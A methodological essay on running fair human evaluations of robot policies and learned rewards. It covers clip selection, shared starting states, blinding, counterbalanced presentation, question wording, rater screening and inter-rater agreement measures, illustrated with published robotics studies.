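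A year later, the same group published another version of the comparison in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The paper again reports 20 volunteers, two videos in random order and a vote of 17 to 3 for the method with human feedback. This time the baseline clip came from 30 rewards, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the best. The paper doesn't say whether this is the same vote. If it is, at least one of the two descriptions of the baseline is wrong or incomplete.

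The two descriptions support different conclusions. If a person chose the baseline's best jump from 180 candidates, the baseline had every chance to look human, and its 17 to 3 loss is strong evidence against it. If GPT-4o chose from 30, the baseline may have lost because GPT-4o chose a poor clip. According to the 2025 paper, language models have difficulty judging reward functions from videos as people do. The winning jump had survived several rounds of selection by someone looking for the same quality that the 20 volunteers were asked about.

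Another experiment in that paper shows how much the score depends on how programs are selected. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 15 programs for each of five problems from the 2025 informatics olympiad. With candidates generated the same way, the total score was 184.74 when test results determined which program to keep. When the model chose, the score was 93.39, not far above the 76.99 it earned with a single attempt.

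Selection is legitimate when it is part of the method. A person who uses ICPL ends up with the jump they liked best out of 30, so it would be odd to evaluate a random one. The baseline should then have the same number of candidates and the same kind of picker, and the researchers should repeat the whole search, including the selection, rather than show only the best search. Whether or not selection is part of the method, they should report how many candidates each side had, who chose among them and by what criterion.

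When the claim is about the reward that a search has found, there is a further trap. The winning run probably owes part of its score to luck in training, and the next run with the same reward will not share that luck. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in scores comes from the rewards and the rest from training, and both parts are normal, the expected score of a new run is

$$\mu + \rho\,(x - \mu),$$

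where $x$ is the score of the winning run. For the six humanoids, $\mu$ is about 2.75 and $x$ is 5.94. If half of the variance came from training, a new run with the winning reward would on average score only 4.3. Researchers should therefore use one set of runs to choose the reward and film a fresh set, with new seeds, for the raters, much as Ma and colleagues retrained on EUREKA's final rewards before scoring them.

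The same applies to the saved versions of a policy within a run. Filming the last version is simple and leaves researchers nothing to choose. If they prefer to film the highest-scoring version, they should use the same rule and the same number of saved versions for both rewards.

### Starting both robots from the same state

Even after the policies are fixed, the starting state can favour one of them. In another experiment, Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for a pair of robot arms that had to fold a T-shirt three times and centre it on the table. They ran each policy five times from each of five starting layouts of the shirt. Policy A succeeded in 72% of attempts and policy B in 80%. All the failures came from two of the five layouts.

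| Starting layout | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy layouts | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Two hard layouts | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All layouts | 18 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

If someone happened to film A on the easy layouts and B on the hard ones, they would see success rates of 100% and 50% and conclude that A is much better. With the layouts swapped, A would succeed 30% of the time and B 100%. The actual difference is two successes in 25, which could easily arise by chance.

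The solution is to draw a set of starting states and run both policies from each one. A simulator can load exactly the same state twice. With real robots, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend marking positions in the scene or overlaying a reference image on the camera view while placing the objects. The set should include difficult states if users will encounter them, because two policies that both fold every shirt from easy layouts will look equally reliable, however much they differ on harder ones.

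Even when the objects are matched, other changes in the room can affect a policy. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the layouts. After somebody reorganised the lab, they ran it eight more times from the same four layouts, and it failed every time. At the earlier success rate, the chance of eight failures in a row was less than 1 in 4,000, so something that had changed in the room probably affected the policy. If the team had filmed policy A before the reorganisation and policy B after it, only B would have faced the new conditions. They advise running all policies in one session and alternating between them, so that changes in lighting or equipment affect every policy about equally.

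### Drawing and cutting the clips

Once the runs and starting states are chosen, researchers usually have more video than raters can watch. The safest way to reduce it is to number the rollouts and select some with a random number generator before anyone has looked at them. People who choose by eye tend to pick clips that show what they think the robot has learned.

Failed rollouts have to stay in the pool, even when the humanoid falls over after two seconds and the short video looks like a mistake. If one reward makes the robot fall in 30% of rollouts and the other in 5%, dropping the falls removes the main difference between them. Researchers should leave out a clip only for reasons unrelated to what the robot did, such as a camera fault. They should list these reasons in advance and report how many clips they removed for each method.

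Even a random draw can miss failures when there are few clips. If a robot falls in one rollout out of ten, five random clips will contain no fall 59% of the time, and 20 clips will contain none 12% of the time. Longer recordings help for repetitive work. Holiday Robotics (2026) points out in *HolidayFactory 1.0*, a simulator for industrial tasks, that a robot that succeeds at 95% of single jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, if the jobs are independent. They may not be, since a dropped part can get in the way of the next job. Clips from the same recording can also be dependent, so ten clips cut from one long recording are less informative than ten from separate rollouts.

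Where a clip ends matters as much as which rollout it comes from. In a third task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two robot arms pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The worst policy completed the task in four of 23 attempts, compared with 15 of 18 for the best. It flipped the pancake all 23 times but then had trouble lifting it. Clips that stop after the flip would make this policy look as good as the best one.

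All clips should cover the whole task or, if it is too long, the same randomly chosen stretches of time. Falls need a separate rule because many simulators end a rollout when the robot falls. If researchers trim both clips in a pair to the shorter length, a humanoid that falls after three seconds appears next to one that runs well for three seconds, and the rater can't see that the second robot kept running. It is better to fix the length at, say, ten seconds and hold the last frame of the robot that fell. Both clips should also have the same playback speed, resolution, background and lighting.

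The camera view can mislead even careful viewers. In the ICPL running trial with the six scores, the volunteer judged speed by how soon each humanoid left the picture. The two fastest robots ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.520 over the one that scored 5.937. A camera that follows the robot at a fixed distance, over a floor with a visible grid, would have made the comparison easier. Yu and colleagues left out another task, in which a four-legged robot had to follow random velocity commands, because viewers could not tell from the video whether it did. Drawing the commanded direction as an arrow on the ground might have solved this.

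Depth is especially hard to judge in videos of a robot handling objects. From a single fixed camera, a gripper hovering in front of an object can look as if it is holding it. The risk is greater when people's judgements of videos also shaped the reward, because training may have favoured behaviour that only looks right from the usual camera angle. Evaluators are much more likely to notice such behaviour if they see two synchronised views side by side, at least one of which was not used during training.

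For the humanoid, the researchers might train five policies on each reward and keep the last saved version of each. They would draw four starting states at random and film every policy for ten seconds from each state, using the same following camera. This gives 20 clips per reward. For each starting state, they would randomly pair the five clips from the learned reward with the five from the baseline, making 20 pairs in total. Each clip appears once, both robots in a pair start from the same state, and no one hand-picks the clips. Because the 20 pairs come from only ten training runs, they carry less information than 20 pairs from separate runs would.

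## Blinding, presentation order and the wording of the question

How the humanoid study presents its 20 pairs of clips can bias raters' answers. Raters who know which clip came from the new reward may judge it more kindly or more harshly. Raters may also favour whichever clip is on the left, or agree with whatever statement the researchers show them. Recruiting more raters doesn't remove these biases, and only gives a more precise estimate of a biased win rate.

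### Who can be blind

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated above the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them counted this as a failure and the third as a success. Knowing which policy is running may be enough to decide an evaluator's verdict on a trial this ambiguous.

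Blinding matters for the robot's operator as well as for the raters, because the operator places the objects, starts the run and often decides when to stop it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks with policies trained on one. When the task was to turn a mug the right way up, real robots succeeded more often than simulated ones. A time limit ended each simulated attempt, whereas an operator ended the real ones. When the team cut the real recordings at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. An operator who knows which policy is running could therefore raise its measured success rate by waiting longer before ending the attempt.

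Software can keep the operator blind by choosing the policy and displaying only a run number. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations run the evaluation, because they know how to set up the scene for the robot to succeed. A simulated study has no operator beside the robot, but the clips still have to be rendered and cut, and a script can do this the same way for every clip.

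The analyst decides which judgements to exclude, how to count ties and which test to run. A colleague can easily blind the analyst by replacing the methods' names in the data file with X and Y, and revealing which is which only after the analyst has settled these decisions.

### How raters can tell the methods apart

Researchers should give the video files random codes as names, because a filename like "ours_seed3" can reveal the method even when its name is hidden on the screen. Someone who has no contact with the raters should keep the key. The learned reward's clip must not always appear on the same side, because a rater who works out the pattern can answer without watching.

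Differences in video format can also reveal to raters which method produced a video. *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI models that generate videos of robots at work, and converts all the videos to the same resolution, number of frames and frame rate before scoring them with automatic metrics. The same conversion would stop human raters from recognising a method by its video format.

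The robot's appearance may also influence raters who do not know which method they are watching. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched a robot arm move a soft toy and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. A tablet on the robot displayed either a cute face with large eyes or a plainer face with small eyes. The movements for both came from the same set of recordings. Participants gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism on average, and the plain one 1.71 times as much. The evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test), but it is easy to render both methods' robots with the same body, colours and background.

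Editing can't hide a distinctive way of moving. In one of the TRI team's simulated tasks, a policy left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 attempts, and anyone who watched a few of those attempts would soon recognise it. A rater who works on the project would then know which method was used. Outside raters wouldn't know the method, but they may decide early that they dislike a humanoid that hops, and repeat that judgement whenever it appears. To limit this, each rater should see each policy only once or twice. In the humanoid study, a rater who judges the five pairs from one starting state sees each of the ten policies once.

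### Testing whether the blinding worked

To check the blinding, researchers can show raters a pair again, tell them that one clip in each pair came from a new method, and ask which clip it was. They should do this after all the comparisons, because the question reveals that the researchers are testing a method of their own. If 20 raters guess independently and at random, about ten will be right. Fifteen or more correct guesses would be surprising, because the p-value for 15 is 4% in a two-sided binomial test.

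Correct guesses about which clip came from the new method don't prove that the blinding failed. Many raters will assume that the new method is better and name the clip they preferred. If the learned reward has a win rate of 70%, this strategy alone makes 70% of guesses correct.

The raters who preferred the baseline's clip are more informative. Suppose 100 raters each judge one pair, and 30 prefer the baseline. If these 30 guess that the clip they like came from the learned reward, nearly all of them will be wrong. If 24 of them correctly identify the learned reward's clip, they must have used some other clue. Asking raters to explain their guesses may reveal that clue.

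Researchers can run a second test before the study, without raters. A colleague studies a few labelled examples, then sees only the first frame and file properties of each clip in the 20 pairs and tries to pick the learned reward's clip in each pair. Both robots in a pair start from the same state, so the first frames should look the same and the colleague should do no better than chance. A colleague who gets 15 or more right has probably found a clue in the rendering or the files, which the researchers can still remove.

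### Allocating sides and orders

Tossing a coin for each pair to decide which clip goes on the left prevents a predictable pattern, but the split can be uneven. With 20 pairs, there is an 11.5% chance that one method appears on the left at least 14 times. Counterbalancing puts each method on each side equally often.

Suppose that raters choose the learned reward's clip with probability $w + b$ when it is on the left and $w - b$ when it is on the right. If it appears equally often on both sides, the average is $w$. If it is always on the left, the study measures $w + b$, so with a bias of ten percentage points, raters would appear to prefer the learned reward by 60% to 40% over an equally good one.

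Careless answers pull the measured win rate toward 50% even when presentation order is counterbalanced. If raters pick the left clip without watching in 10% of judgements, a true win rate of 70% is measured as $0.9 \times 70\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 68\%$.

The order of the pairs needs the same care, since raters may be unsure of their standards at first and tired at the end. The table below gives a schedule for four pairs and four raters. "Left" and "right" refer to the position of the learned reward's clip.

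| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pair 1, left | Pair 2, right | Pair 4, right | Pair 3, left |
| 2 | Pair 2, left | Pair 3, right | Pair 1, right | Pair 4, left |
| 3 | Pair 3, right | Pair 4, left | Pair 2, left | Pair 1, right |
| 4 | Pair 4, right | Pair 1, left | Pair 3, left | Pair 2, right |

Every rater sees the learned reward's clip twice on each side. Across the four raters, the clip also appears twice on each side for every pair and for every place in the order. Each pair appears once in each place and directly follows each other pair once, so no pair always benefits from following a particularly bad one.

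The schedule is balanced but still needs randomising. The steps are:

1. Give every clip a random code and store the key separately.
2. Shuffle the real pairs and number them 1 to 4.
3. Shuffle the rows of the table and assign them to raters as they arrive.
4. Toss a coin once, and if it lands heads, swap left and right throughout the table.
5. Have the software run the schedule and record what each rater actually saw.

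The researchers repeat the procedure for each additional group of four raters. With 20 pairs, a full table of this kind needs 20 raters. A simpler alternative is to give each rater the pairs in a new random order. One rater sees the learned reward's clip on the left in ten randomly chosen pairs, and the next rater sees the same pairs with the sides reversed. If raters drop out, the balance is no longer exact, so the recorded sides are worth checking before analysing the answers.

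When the two clips play one after the other, the same rules apply to their order. Side-by-side clips put less strain on memory, but people watching a physical robot usually have to see one policy at a time.

### What the first robot does to the second

In the UWU study, participants gave the first robot they saw an average overall rating of 3.86 out of 5 and the second 3.35. With only 14 participants and widely spread ratings, the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, a study that always showed the learned reward first would give that reward an advantage of about half a point.

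The cuteness ratings show something subtler.

| | Seen first | Seen second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cute face | 3.71 | 4.29 | 4.00 |
| Plain face | 3.14 | 2.43 | 2.79 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 1.86 | 1.21 |

Participants rated the cute robot as cuter, and the plain one as plainer, when they saw it after the other robot. Eggers and colleagues suggest that participants used the first robot as a baseline for rating the second. Among people who had seen only one robot, the two robots' ratings differed by 0.57 points, less than half the average difference of 1.21. These figures are rough because each group had about seven people, but they are consistent with comparison exaggerating differences.

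Counterbalancing puts each robot second equally often, but it doesn't remove the contrast effect, which raises the cute robot's ratings and lowers the plain one's. That is fine for a study of which robot people prefer when they see both. A company whose customers will see only one of the robots may care more about the ratings each robot gets when it is seen first.

Eggers and colleagues propose giving participants an unrelated task between the two robots, though they expect the first robot to still have some influence. When raters compare clips, a few practice pairs at the start give them a baseline before their answers count. These pairs should come from policies outside the study and show both good and bad behaviour.

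### Interleaving trials on a real robot

Researchers should alternate between policies within a session because changes in the lab can affect the results. The T-shirt policy, for example, failed every time after somebody reorganised the lab. If a study takes several sessions, researchers should run all policies equally often in each one.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrate this with two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. The evaluator had no part in the data collection or training and didn't know which policy was running. Each policy ran 12 times on the first day and eight times four days later, so a change in the room between those days would not have favoured either one. Each policy made two attempts from each of ten starting layouts. One succeeded 13 times out of 20 and the other 14 times.

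Running two policies in strict alternation (A, B, A, B) slightly favors A if the equipment slowly wears out, because each A run comes before its paired B run. It also lets an evaluator who notices the pattern know which policy is running. The TRI team avoided both problems by dividing its real-robot trials into bundles. A bundle contains one attempt by every policy from the same starting condition, in random order. The evaluator restores the scene between runs and moves on to a new starting condition only when the bundle is complete. With three policies and 50 attempts each, a task takes 50 bundles, or 150 runs.

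Bundles also protect against interruptions. If the robot breaks down after 30 bundles, every policy has had the same 30 starting conditions. But bundles weaken blinding when there are only two policies, because an evaluator who recognises the policy in one run also knows which policy is in the other.

The UWU study had a breakdown of this kind when the robot's gripper stopped working on the second day. It worked again for the last three participants. People who saw the broken gripper liked the robot less overall. But every participant judged both faces in one sitting, so the fault affected both, and the ratio of praise to criticism followed a similar pattern whether or not the gripper was working. If Eggers and colleagues had tested the cute face on one day and the plain face on the next, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the fault for an effect of the face.

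### Keeping scores off the screen

Raters can sometimes infer the expected answer from the interface. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses people's preferences to learn a correction to a rough reward, such as a handwritten guess. In one experiment, five volunteers compared short animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The interface showed the animations side by side, with each one's total reward above it. Volunteers chose with the arrow keys, and the researchers asked them to avoid ties.

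Cao and colleagues defend the display by saying that the numbers served "only as a soft reference", since people don't judge by total reward alone. This is reasonable up to a point, because the answers were used to train the reward, and the method was judged by its success rate in the simulator rather than by the volunteers' opinion. But a volunteer who can't see a difference and has to choose anyway will be tempted to pick the larger number. Some of the 400 answers may therefore contain little human judgement, which makes the experiment a weaker test of learning from people.

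In an evaluation the same display would be much more harmful. If the numbers come from the learned reward, the robot trained on that reward will usually have the clip with the larger number, because it was trained to score highly. If its clip always has the larger number, and raters follow the number in 30% of judgements and have no preference in the rest, the learned reward's win rate will be $0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 65\%$, although the two robots are equally good. A label-agreement study would have a similar problem, since the reward function would get credit for matching answers that its own numbers had influenced.

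Researchers who collect training labels with scores on the screen can recruit new raters for the evaluation and show them only the clips. They can also measure the scores' influence by hiding the scores in a random half of the training comparisons and checking how much less often people then choose the higher-scoring clip.

### Choosing how raters answer

Raters can answer in several ways. For the humanoid, the options might look like this:

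| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which robot runs more naturally? Left or right |
| Choice with ties | The same question, with "about equal" as a third answer |
| Rating scale | How natural is this run, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)? |
| Rubric | Did the robot fall? Did it use both legs? Yes or no |

A forced choice is quick and gives the win rate directly. It doesn't reveal whether raters saw a difference. If a share $t$ of raters see none and guess, and a share $v$ of the others prefer the learned reward, the win rate is

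$$W = (1 - t)\,v + \frac{t}{2}.$$

With $t = 40\%$ and $v = 80\%$, the win rate is 68%. It would also be 68% if everyone saw a difference and 68% preferred the learned reward. The robots would be much harder to tell apart in the first case. Side bias is likely to be strongest among people who are guessing.

Allowing ties separates the two cases. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe the answers with a model in which a clip has to be noticeably better before a rater chooses it. If the rater's own reward function gives the clips totals $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probabilities are

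$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + r_2 - r_1}}, \qquad P(2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + r_1 - r_2}},$$

$$P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(1)\,P(2),$$

where $\delta$ sets how large a difference has to be before the rater notices it. When $\delta = 0$, nobody answers "about equal". With $\delta = 1$ and equally good clips, 46% of answers are ties and 27% go to each clip. If the first clip is better by 2, it receives 73% of answers and the second 5%, and the remaining 22% are ties.

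Bıyık and colleagues found that simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they could answer "about equal". This is weak evidence about people, because the simulated users followed the same formula. The human participants did not have that option. Allowing ties has a practical drawback, because the threshold $\delta$ varies from person to person. Some raters answer "about equal" whenever they hesitate, and others never do. Researchers also have to decide in advance how the analysis will count ties.

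A good compromise is to require a forced choice and then ask whether the rater could tell the clips apart. Bıyık and colleagues asked such a question because they suspected that one of their two algorithms often showed people indistinguishable motions. The answers confirmed this suspicion in both simulated tasks.

Rating scales can show when both robots are bad, which a comparison can't. A learned reward may win 80% of comparisons because its humanoid stumbles slightly less than the other. But people use scales differently and adjust their standards as they go, as the cuteness ratings suggest. If raters score single clips, the schedule should mix clips from the two methods throughout the session.

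Rubrics suit questions of fact. In the energy-bar comparison, the two policies had nearly the same success rate but failed for different reasons. In six of its seven failures, one policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. The other picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A forced choice between two failed attempts would not have revealed this difference.

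Rubric items have to be specific. For the ice task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues would replace "poured the ice into the sink" with a criterion that also requires the robot to return the cup to the table without tipping it over. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else apply them, since a newcomer will notice gaps that the designer fills in without thinking.

Abuelsamen (2026) argues in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers, that other researchers can repeat a test that specifies a distance, a duration and a number of trials, but not one that relies on a rubric. This seems too strict for rubrics made of plain yes-or-no questions. The TRI team had people who hadn't run the robots check the answers for about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts. These checkers disagreed with the original verdict on success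 in 2.31% of cases and with the answers to rubric questions in 6.25%. That is good agreement, but they worked with the same recordings in the same organisation, and another laboratory might find it harder to achieve.

Exact criteria alone don't make studies comparable. One grasping paper in Abuelsamen's survey requires the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another requires half a second in simulation.

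For the humanoid, raters could first make a forced choice about which run looks more natural, then fill in a short rubric about falls and leg use. If the rubric came first, it would draw their attention to falls just before they judged naturalness.

### Wording the question

The study by Bıyık and colleagues contains both a fair question and a lopsided one. It compared two algorithms for choosing the pairs of motions that a robot asks people to compare. Volume removal chooses the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. A pair of identical motions is optimal by this measure, although the answer gives no information. Information gain chooses a question whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

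Each participant answered 15 questions from each algorithm in random order, without knowing which algorithm had produced each question. After each question, they rated how much they agreed with the statement that choosing had been easy. They found the questions from information gain easier (p < 0.005). Some people tend to agree with any statement, which is called acquiescence bias. This doesn't favor either algorithm here, because participants rated both with the same statement and the bias raised both scores.

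At the end of the two simulated tasks, the 15 participants saw two trajectories. Trajectory A was the best according to the reward learned with information gain, and trajectory B was the best according to the reward learned with volume removal. Participants rated the statement "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). This time, acquiescence favours only information gain, because someone with no preference who tends to agree will answer 5 instead of 4.

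Randomising the labels, so that A stood for information gain for half the participants, would have solved the problem. Bıyık and colleagues do not report doing this. In the footnote to their description of A and B, they explain only that they left the physical robot out of this comparison because computing the best trajectories for it would have taken too long.

Participants significantly preferred A in both tasks (p < 0.05). If the answers had a standard deviation of one point, acquiescence that shifted the average by about 0.55 points would be enough to produce such a result with 15 people. The preference ratings are therefore weaker evidence than one would assume from the p-values. Bıyık and colleagues may well be right that information gain learns better rewards, since it also needed fewer questions in their simulations.

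Researchers who want to keep a statement can reverse it for half of the participants. Let $d$ be the true preference for A on the seven-point scale and $a$ the shift due to acquiescence. The original statement receives an average rating of $4 + d + a$. The reversed statement, "Trajectory B better aligns with my preferences than trajectory A", receives $4 - d + a$, which becomes $4 + d - a$ after subtracting it from 8. Averaging the two cancels the acquiescence and leaves $4 + d$. For example, if the original statement is rated 5.0 and the reversed one 3.8, the reversed rating becomes 4.2 and the average is 4.6, so $d = 0.6$ and $a = 0.4$.

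It is simpler to ask a neutral question, such as "Which trajectory better matches your preferences?", with a scale from "definitely A" to "definitely B" and "no difference" in the middle. A and B should still be assigned at random, because people may favour whichever trajectory comes first.

The question should also name the quality the researchers want to measure. If they ask which humanoid runs "better", some raters will judge speed and others style. A win rate of 50% could then mean that the two robots are alike, or that one is faster and the other more graceful.

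## Recruiting raters, screening them and measuring their agreement

The win rate depends on who answers the question, even when the question is well worded. Suppose a learned reward makes a household robot move faster, and 80% of engineers but only 40% of elderly residents prefer the faster robot. A panel with three engineers for every resident would give a win rate of 70%, and one with three residents for every engineer would give 50%. If the robot will work in a care home, the residents' 40% is more useful than either panel's figure.

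### Whose judgement counts

A method's developers are the easiest raters to recruit but the least suitable, because they want the method to win and have usually watched enough of its policies to recognise them. Colleagues from the same laboratory have less at stake, but they know how robots tend to fail and may forgive a stumble that would alarm other people. Both groups are useful in a pilot to check that the clips play properly and the question makes sense.

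Experts are worth paying for when the question needs expertise. A physiotherapist may see that a gait would injure a person who copied it, and a mechanical engineer may see that a motion would wear out a gearbox. Their opinion counts no more than anyone else's on whether a robot is pleasant to have around.

Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, are cheap, numerous and unconnected with the project. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare six robot policies in simulated scenes built from real videos, and collected 8,749 pairwise judgements. They describe their raters as everyday end-users, the people whom robots are meant to serve. This description is fair for a task like putting a carrot on a plate, but it would be less convincing for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, because nurses and patients know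 things about that task that a random crowdworker doesn't.

People whose preferences shaped a reward function should not evaluate it. If the five people who labelled the training data happen to like long strides, the reward function will favour long strides, the humanoid will learn to take them, and the same five people will approve. They are also likely to repeat any mistakes they made while labelling, such as thinking that a hovering gripper is holding an object. Both effects bias the comparison against the baseline. Researchers should therefore recruit new raters, as Hazra and colleagues did for REvolve. The exception is a teach-and-judge study, in which the same people teach the robot and judge the result.

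### Screening raters

After the practice pairs, a qualification quiz tests whether raters have understood the task, and attention checks during the session test whether they are still watching.

In RobotArena ∞, Jangir and colleagues used the first ten pairs of videos as a quiz. Each of these pairs had an obvious winner, and workers had to get at least eight right to continue. For every pair, workers also had to describe what each robot did before choosing between them. Jangir and colleagues found that written justifications made the answers more accurate, but they don't say by how much. They also don't report how many workers took part or passed the quiz, so it is hard to tell how strict the screening was.

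The quiz screens out most people who guess. Someone who picks one of the two videos at random has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right. But it rarely screens out people who are careless some of the time. A rater who guesses on 20% of pairs and answers the rest correctly will be right 90% of the time and has a 93% chance of passing. The quiz also can't detect raters who lose interest after an hour.

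Attention checks can catch raters who guess throughout without excluding many who are mostly attentive, provided that a single failure doesn't disqualify a rater. Suppose that a session includes five extra pairs with an obvious winner. Excluding raters after one failure would remove 41% of those who guess only 20% of the time. Excluding them after two failures would remove only 8% of this group and still catch 81% of those who guess throughout.

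Quiz questions must have answers that no honest rater would dispute. If researchers mark the smooth gait as correct and the fast one as wrong, they will remove everyone who prefers speed and keep only raters who agree with them. Researchers studying naturalness could instead ask which robot fell over. Quiz pairs, like practice pairs, should come from policies that are not being compared.

### Deciding whom to exclude

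Researchers should write down the exclusion rules before they see any results. Suppose that 100 raters judge one pair each and 58 prefer the learned reward, which gives a p-value of 13%. The researchers then notice that six raters who preferred the baseline answered suspiciously fast. Without those six, the result is 58 out of 94, and the p-value falls to about 3%. Some of the raters who preferred the learned reward may have been just as fast, but the researchers had no reason to check them.

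The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. Researchers may try a time limit, a stricter one, a limit on failed checks, and a combination, then keep the version that gives the clearest result. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one of the four gives a false positive can be as high as 20%.

Some exclusion rules bias the results even when researchers fix them in advance. Excluding raters who often disagree with the majority pushes the win rate away from 50% and makes the raters seem to agree more than they did. Excluding fast answers can remove the pairs with the worst failures, because a rater can reasonably decide within three seconds when one humanoid falls after two seconds. It is better to exclude raters who fail the attention checks, which have nothing to do with either method. Researchers should report how many raters they excluded and give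 the result with and without them.

### Measuring agreement

If several raters judge the same pairs, researchers can measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters gave the same answer. It is hard to interpret alone because raters tend to agree more often by chance when there are fewer possible answers. In *RoboWorM* (2026), an evaluation of AI models that generate robot videos, two raters gave exactly the same answer in 53.6% of 8,093 judgements about physics. That would be barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers, but well above the 20% expected with five.

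Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each rater gave the same mix of answers but without regard to the clips. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 prefers learned | Rater 2 prefers baseline |
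|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers learned | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1 prefers baseline | 5 | 5 |

Two raters judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 90 of them, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each prefers the learned reward 90% of the time, so by chance they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of pairs. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$. If the 90 agreements had been split evenly between the two methods, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

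A low kappa can thus be a side effect of a clear result. Researchers can easily avoid this in a paired comparison by labeling the two clips in each pair A and B at random and computing kappa on these labels instead of on the methods. Each label then wins about half the time, and the raters in the table get a kappa of about 0.80. This kappa measures whether raters agree more than people who answer without watching. The original kappa measures whether they agree about which pairs are the exceptions, and ten or so exceptions are too few to measure that well.

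Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some clips:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two answers about the same clip, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn at random from the whole study. On a rating scale, researchers can count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 3 versus 4. Like kappa, alpha can rank studies differently from percentage agreement. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models document physical work, had people judge whether video frames were acceptable. On one set of frames, raters agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.53. On another, they agreed 78% of the time, but alpha was 0.56.

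Agreement also varies with what people watch. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two people independently annotate each of 914 robot clips. Kappa for whether a clip contained a failure was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. The annotators agreed less about how serious a failure was, with an alpha of 0.58 overall. The long clips may have shown harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Still, agreement in a pilot with ten-second clips is a poor guide to agreement on two-minute clips.

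### Telling carelessness from taste

Raters can disagree because their preferences differ, even when they all rate carefully. Suppose half of them always prefer the faster humanoid and half always prefer the steadier one. Two raters picked at random will agree about 50% of the time, the same rate as if everyone had guessed, even though these raters' answers reliably record their preferences and guesses carry no information about them.

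Researchers can distinguish the two by showing each rater a few pairs twice, far apart in the session and with the sides swapped. People with firm but different tastes will repeat their own answers. People who guess will repeat them half the time, and people who always press the left key will contradict themselves every time. If a rater guesses on a share $g$ of occasions and otherwise gives a consistent answer, the expected self-agreement is

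$$\frac{1 + (1 - g)^2}{2},$$

which is 82% when $g$ is 20%. This probably overestimates carelessness, because an attentive rater may also waver between two clips that are nearly equal. Attention checks help here, since nobody should waver about those. If raters pass the checks and repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, the study has found a real difference in taste. It should then report how opinion divides, because an average would describe neither group.

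### What noise costs

If a fraction $g$ = 20% of judgements are random, a true win rate of 70% appears as 66%. The number of independent judgements needed for 80% power then rises from about 47 to 75, by the usual sample-size formula for comparing a win rate with 50%. A study planned with 47 judgements will therefore miss the difference more often than intended. If the attention checks give a good estimate of $g$, researchers can correct the observed win rate with $(W_{\text{observed}} - g/2)/(1 - g)$, though this doesn't restore the lost precision.

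Label-agreement studies have a similar problem. Suppose that each human label is right with probability $q$, and that the errors have nothing to do with the errors of the reward function. A reward function whose true agreement is $L$ then has a measured agreement of

$$qL + (1 - q)(1 - L) = (2q - 1)L + (1 - q).$$

The last term is the same for every reward function, so the gap between any two is multiplied by $2q - 1$. With $q = 85\%$, two reward functions with true agreements of 78% and 72% have measured agreements of 69.6% and 65.4%, which reduces the gap from 6 points to 4.2.

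We can't observe $q$ directly, but we can estimate it from how often labellers agree. Under the same assumptions, two independent labellers agree with probability $A = q^2 + (1 - q)^2$, which gives $2q - 1 = \sqrt{2A - 1}$. If they agree on 74.5% of pairs, each labeller is right 85% of the time and measured gaps are 0.7 times their true size. One remedy is to take the majority vote of three such labellers per pair, which is right 94% of the time. The six-point gap then appears as about 5.3 points, but this requires three times as many labels.

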